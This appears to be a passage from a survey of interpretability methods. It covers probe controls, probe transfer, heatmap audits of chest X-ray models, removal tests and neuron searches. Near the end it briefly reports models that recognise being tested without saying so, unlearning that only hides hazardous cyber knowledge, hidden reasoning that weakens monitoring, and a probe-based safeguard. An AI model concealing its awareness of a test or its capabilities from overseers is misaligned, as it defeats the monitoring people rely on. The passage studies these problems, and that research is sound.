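Researchers have taken accuracy on the control task as a measure of the probe's own capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that this accuracy also depends on the features, because it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model. Low selectivity may therefore be due to features that identify words very clearly, not just to a probe that is too flexible.

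A random network is a useful control. A probe may do fairly well on random layers because they can preserve much of the input, so only the improvement over this baseline is evidence that training added something. For weakly supervised models, a better baseline is often the pretrained network before training on the coarse labels. Otherwise researchers may attribute to the coarse labels something the network had already learned, as could have happened with verb tense in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments.

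The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. Suppose half of the hidden states in a study come from step 2 of a chain of reasoning, where 20% lead to success, and half come from step 9, where 80% do. A probe that detects only the step number will have an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling all the labels would not reveal this, because it would also remove the link between step number and success.

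*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves the problem by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. In the example, a control probe would also reach 0.80, so the selectivity would be zero. In the actual experiments, all 50 probes for the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another. The probes for object binding would need a similar control, with labels shuffled only among pairs of patches that are equally far apart.

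A linear probe can miss information that the features encode nonlinearly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checks for this by adding a probe with a hidden layer. In networks where the linear probe did badly, the nonlinear one generally did slightly worse, so the linear probe's simplicity didn't cause the failure.

### Probes outside their own dataset

A probe can pass these controls and still fail on new data. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, fitted linear probes to six open language models to detect whether a question can be answered. Their six datasets covered three reasons a question might be unanswerable: a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage doesn't contain the answer, or nobody knows the answer. They then applied each probe to the other datasets without refitting it.

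| Where the probe learned and where it was tested | AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, average | 0.94–0.98 |
| Two sets of maths problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Two sets of passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths problems and one set of passages (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths problems and the other set (MuSiQue) | 0.17–0.90 |
| Questions nobody can answer, then maths problems (SelfAware to SUM) | 0.46–0.57 |

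Guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.17 means the probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Probes transferred well between datasets whose items were unanswerable for the same reason. When the reasons differed, the results depended on the model and the layer. For example, at a layer chosen using only four of the datasets, the lowest score for transfer between maths problems and passages was 0.66.

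A dataset can mislead a probe for questions that nobody can answer. In SelfAware, the answerable questions come from trivia collections and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the two groups differ in style. A classifier that uses only word frequencies separates them with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers removed the part of the models' activity that word frequencies could predict, transfer from SelfAware to maths problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They conclude that it is still unresolved whether models represent this kind of unanswerability separately.

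Dialogue was harder still. In 423 conversations, a user revealed the details of a task one turn at a time, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions scored only 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers. New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, compared with about 0.49 with shuffled labels, so they were highly selective by the usual control. But a classifier based on the words in the user's messages scored 0.91.

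The dialogue result shows that high selectivity isn't enough to establish that features encode a property, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that they do. A control with shuffled labels can rule out memorization, but it can't distinguish the intended property from a surface cue that correlates with it. Distinguishing them requires data in which one occurs without the other, like Raff and Holt's synthetic bags.

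Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model can act on the information. Kamiński and colleagues made four models ask a clarifying question whenever the dialogue probe detected missing information. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came at a suitable moment, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random moments. Yet only two of the four models completed more tasks than they did without the probe. Most of the problem lay in how the models used the clarification. Even when the true labels replaced the probe, the success rate rose by at most eight percentage points, and one model still completed fewer tasks than with no intervention.

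A probe can still be a useful detector without measuring an ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 describes a safeguard in which a probe screens all traffic for harmful hacking requests. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

### Fine-tuning on a few labels

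Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A researcher trains a pretrained model further on perhaps 20 labelled examples and trains a copy with random starting weights on the same 20. If the pretrained model does much better on new examples, its earlier training must have contributed something that the few labels did not.

Twenty yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2²⁰, or about a million, candidate rules. A large network can represent far more rules than that, so if it generalizes well from 20 labels, something else must have narrowed the choice. The copy with random weights shows how much of that narrowing comes from the network's design. A result from only a few labels is hard to interpret without such a copy. For example, Cole and colleagues' animal detector did well with 25 photos per species, but it also benefited from ImageNet training.

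A clear advantage for the pretrained model doesn't prove that it had the ability before it saw the new labels. Suppose its features include separate numbers for trains and rails, but its output uses only the one for rails. A few labelled patches are enough to make it use the one for trains instead. The model learned the distinction in earlier training, but learned how to use it from the new labels. The opposite error, concluding from a poor result that the ability was absent, is also common. Training on so few examples can overfit or disturb useful features, so the procedure may have caused the poor result.

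Fine-tuning can also test how a network generalizes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) investigates whether a network has learned a particular world model, such as Newtonian mechanics from the orbits of planets. A network could predict orbits well without learning Newtonian mechanics. The paper's inductive bias probe repeatedly fits the network to small artificial datasets consistent with the proposed world model, then checks whether the functions it learns follow that model's rules on new inputs.

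Suppose a network is trained on sequences of moves along a line. If it tracks position, it should treat "left, right" and "right, left" as equivalent, because both end at the starting point. A researcher can test this by giving each position a random label, fine-tuning the network on a few sequences and testing it on others. A network that tracks position and has learned the label for "left, right" should give "right, left" the same label. A network that responds only to the last move would instead group "right, left" with "left, left". Repeating the test with many random labellings makes it unlikely that the network succeeds only because one labelling happens to suit it.

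A researcher can run this test without knowing where or how the network stores positions, but needs a proposed world model to compare the network with. The result may also depend on the fine-tuning method.

### Heatmaps and the evidence behind an answer

Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how the output changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used it to check heatmaps from vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. If a model reports an enlarged heart and its heatmap highlights the heart, a doctor may assume the model based its answer on that region.

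The audit tested the heatmaps in three ways:

- Boxes: whether attention covered the boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings more than it covered shifted boxes, distant random boxes or boxes of random size.
- Pixel masks: how often the map's highest point fell inside a radiologist's outline, and how much of the map's total did, compared with shuffled controls.
- Occlusion: whether attention was highest on the patches that mattered most. The researchers replaced each patch with grey, one at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened.

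MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, did worse than chance at attending to the radiologists' boxes. Its attention covered 3.7% of them, compared with 4.2% of the shifted boxes, 5.2% of the distant boxes and 4.8% of the randomly sized boxes. The table shows the occlusion results, and its last two columns give the share of each map that fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion effect | Occlusion effect in box | Attention in box |
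|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The attention heatmaps understated how much MedGemma's answers depended on the marked findings and greatly overstated it for Qwen3-VL. For LLaVA-RAD, attention and dependence were positively correlated, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its answers hardly depended on the image.

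The attention maps average over many heads, which could hide a few that follow the findings. But integrated gradients, which doesn't use attention, also correlated negatively with the occlusion results for MedGemma. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma's attention were positive but only 0.05 to 0.06, so the maps were still almost useless as a guide to what matters.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, while two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. They take this as evidence that a good map can pass the tests. The contrast looks smaller in the detailed figures, which include the classifiers' results on pixel masks and one further test, but not on boxes or single-patch occlusion. The highest point of the map from the classifier DenseNet fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases,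 while some MedGemma maps did better, at 44% to 51%. The case against the vision-language heatmaps therefore rests mainly on boxes and occlusion.

One specialist model, CheXagent, didn't provide an attention map, so the researchers tested only its answers. On one dataset, hiding the region a radiologist had boxed weakened its answers much more than hiding a random region of the same size, but on the other there was no clear difference. The result depended on the dataset, as it did with the probes for unanswerable questions.

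### How removal tests can mislead

Hiding a patch with grey also creates an image unlike any the model was trained on, and that alone may change the output. Poolpol and colleagues measured this problem in a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one.

The deletion test removes patches in order of their importance on the heatmap and tracks the model's confidence. If the heatmap is right, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The researchers tried replacing patches with fixed black and white values far outside the normal range, and with the darkest value in each scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the image alone and excludes the patch from the transformer's computation.

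| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best heatmap scored only 0.009 better than a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best heatmaps scored 0.176 better than random. The black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were placed, so a researcher who used only them would have concluded that none of the heatmaps worked.

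Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods changes with the type of removal. But the differences for the two best methods are well within the margin of error, so the stronger finding is that any gap from random nearly disappears. The study covers only one model, which had 57% accuracy, and 116 test scans. It is relevant to the chest X-ray audit because that audit filled patches with grey, though Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried other fills and none produced a positive correlation.

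The comparison can also be unfair to some maps, because a deletion test tracks confidence in one class and so favours maps made for that class. Grad-CAM, a relative of CAM that uses gradients, makes a separate map for each class, while plain attention gives one map for all of them. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its score from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for attention from the last layer.

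Removal tests can miss real dependence when the evidence is redundant. If the train in a photo is painted over, for example, the rails can keep the "train" score high. Similarly, an enlarged heart covers many patches of an X-ray, so hiding one patch may have little effect even if the answer depends entirely on the heart.

The same applies to ablation, which removes part of a model's internal activity. Suppose two separate directions in the features both carry the train score, and a probe reads only one. Removing that direction makes the probe fail even though the score is still present in the other direction, where a new probe fitted after the removal would find it. *Refit the Probe* argues in its subtitle that ablating a single direction isn't a test of necessity.

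If ablation does change the output, removing any equally large part of the activity might have caused similar damage. Removing a random part of the same size shows how much damage to expect.

### Searching without naming the ability first

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular ability. This was easy in the well-known case of protein language models, because the correct answers could be checked against protein structures measured in the laboratory. The models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences and are never given the shape into which a protein folds. Yet some of their attention heads link amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but touch in the folded protein. Biologists call a table of all such touching pairs a contact map.

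Attending to positions that touch can lower the training loss, because a mutation in one amino acid often goes together with a compensating mutation in another that it touches. Suppose position 10 is positively charged and position 50 negatively charged in half the proteins in a family, and the charges are reversed in the rest. A model that predicts the charge at position 50 without using position 10 has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Using position 10 brings the loss to zero. But attention between two positions doesn't prove that they touch, because if A touches B and B touches C, mutations in A and C may also be correlated.

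Most abilities have no such answer key. A feature dictionary is an attempt to list what a layer represents without choosing a target in advance. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, describes the layer's activity x as a sum of learned directions dₖ, each with a strength fₖ of zero or more. Its training minimizes

‖x − Σ fₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ fₖ.

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. People or language models then name each direction based on the inputs that activate it.

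Part of the result comes from the dictionary's own objective. Suppose the model's activity x is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions reconstruct x perfectly, and so does a strength of 2 on the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for two active directions and 2λ for one, so training favors describing the same activity with one concept rather than two.

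Single neurons avoid this extra layer of training. Researchers had largely given up on them because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs, but several studies in 2026 reconsidered them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders can. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job.

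*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "trains" would pass even if the neuron responded to rails, so a stricter test would include passages about rails without trains.

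They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert modules raised its loss by only 2.9%. This would make a search much easier, because only a few neurons matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is too many for anyone to inspect one by one, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

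A neuron's name can also depend on whether one studies its inputs or its effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. When neurons were judged by their effects, they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

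Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning narrows the search to what changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), this comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in fine-tuned models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions revealed cases where it represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

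The objective rewards only reconstruction, so it leaves open whether the descriptions are true. Training could in principle produce a private code between the two copies, in which a false sentence stands for a particular activation. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the researchers still checked their findings with independent methods.

### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

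Prompting a model and scoring its answers can miss an ability the model already has. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) followed generative models during training on artificial data. They plotted each model's progress in a "concept space" with one axis for each independent property of the data, such as colour or size. At certain points, the path through this space turned suddenly. From then on, the researchers could make the model control a concept by changing its internal activity, even though ordinary prompts could not yet do so.

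Such an intervention might itself supply part of the ability, which would make the ability seem to appear earlier than it does. The sudden onset is some evidence against this, since an intervention that supplied the whole ability should work at any point in training. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities in this way, but their evidence comes from toy datasets.

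An ability can also go undetected after developers try to remove it. Shone and Dunlap examined language models after "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. The models' test scores had fallen, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as a test. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely to monitoring their internal activity for immediate safety uses.

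Developers sometimes report skills that they did not set out to train. Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes its skill there to general improvements. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with the browser's sandbox and the model's safeguards switched off. It succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

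"Not deliberately trained" is a weaker claim than "not trained". The model learned from internet text, which includes writing about security, and finding flaws in software uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to see how much of it was relevant. Anthropic found this skill because it had tests for it, and a skill nobody had thought to test for wouldn't have produced a score.

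### Methods and their typical errors

| Method | What a positive result shows | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout with nothing fitted | information is available in a simple form | central objects, or a lucky choice among many heads | information is present in another form |
| Linear probe | a weighted sum of the features predicts the property on similar data | the probe memorizes, or reads position or style | the features hold the information nonlinearly |
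| Fine-tuning on a few labels | earlier training made the task easier to learn | the new labels teach the ability | overfitting, or damage to useful features |
| Inductive bias probe | the network extrapolates as a proposed world model would | another world model makes the same predictions | fine-tuning changes how the network generalizes |
| Occlusion | the output depends on part of the input | the altered image disrupts the model | other parts of the image carry the same evidence |
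| Ablation | the output depends on part of the internal activity | any removal of that size does similar damage | a second copy of the information remains |
| Feature dictionary or neuron search | a direction or neuron goes with a recognizable concept | the description is too broad, or the dictionary creates the feature | the concept is rare or spread over many units |
| Prompts and benchmarks | the model produces correct outputs on the test | a shortcut passes the test | the prompt fails to bring out the ability |
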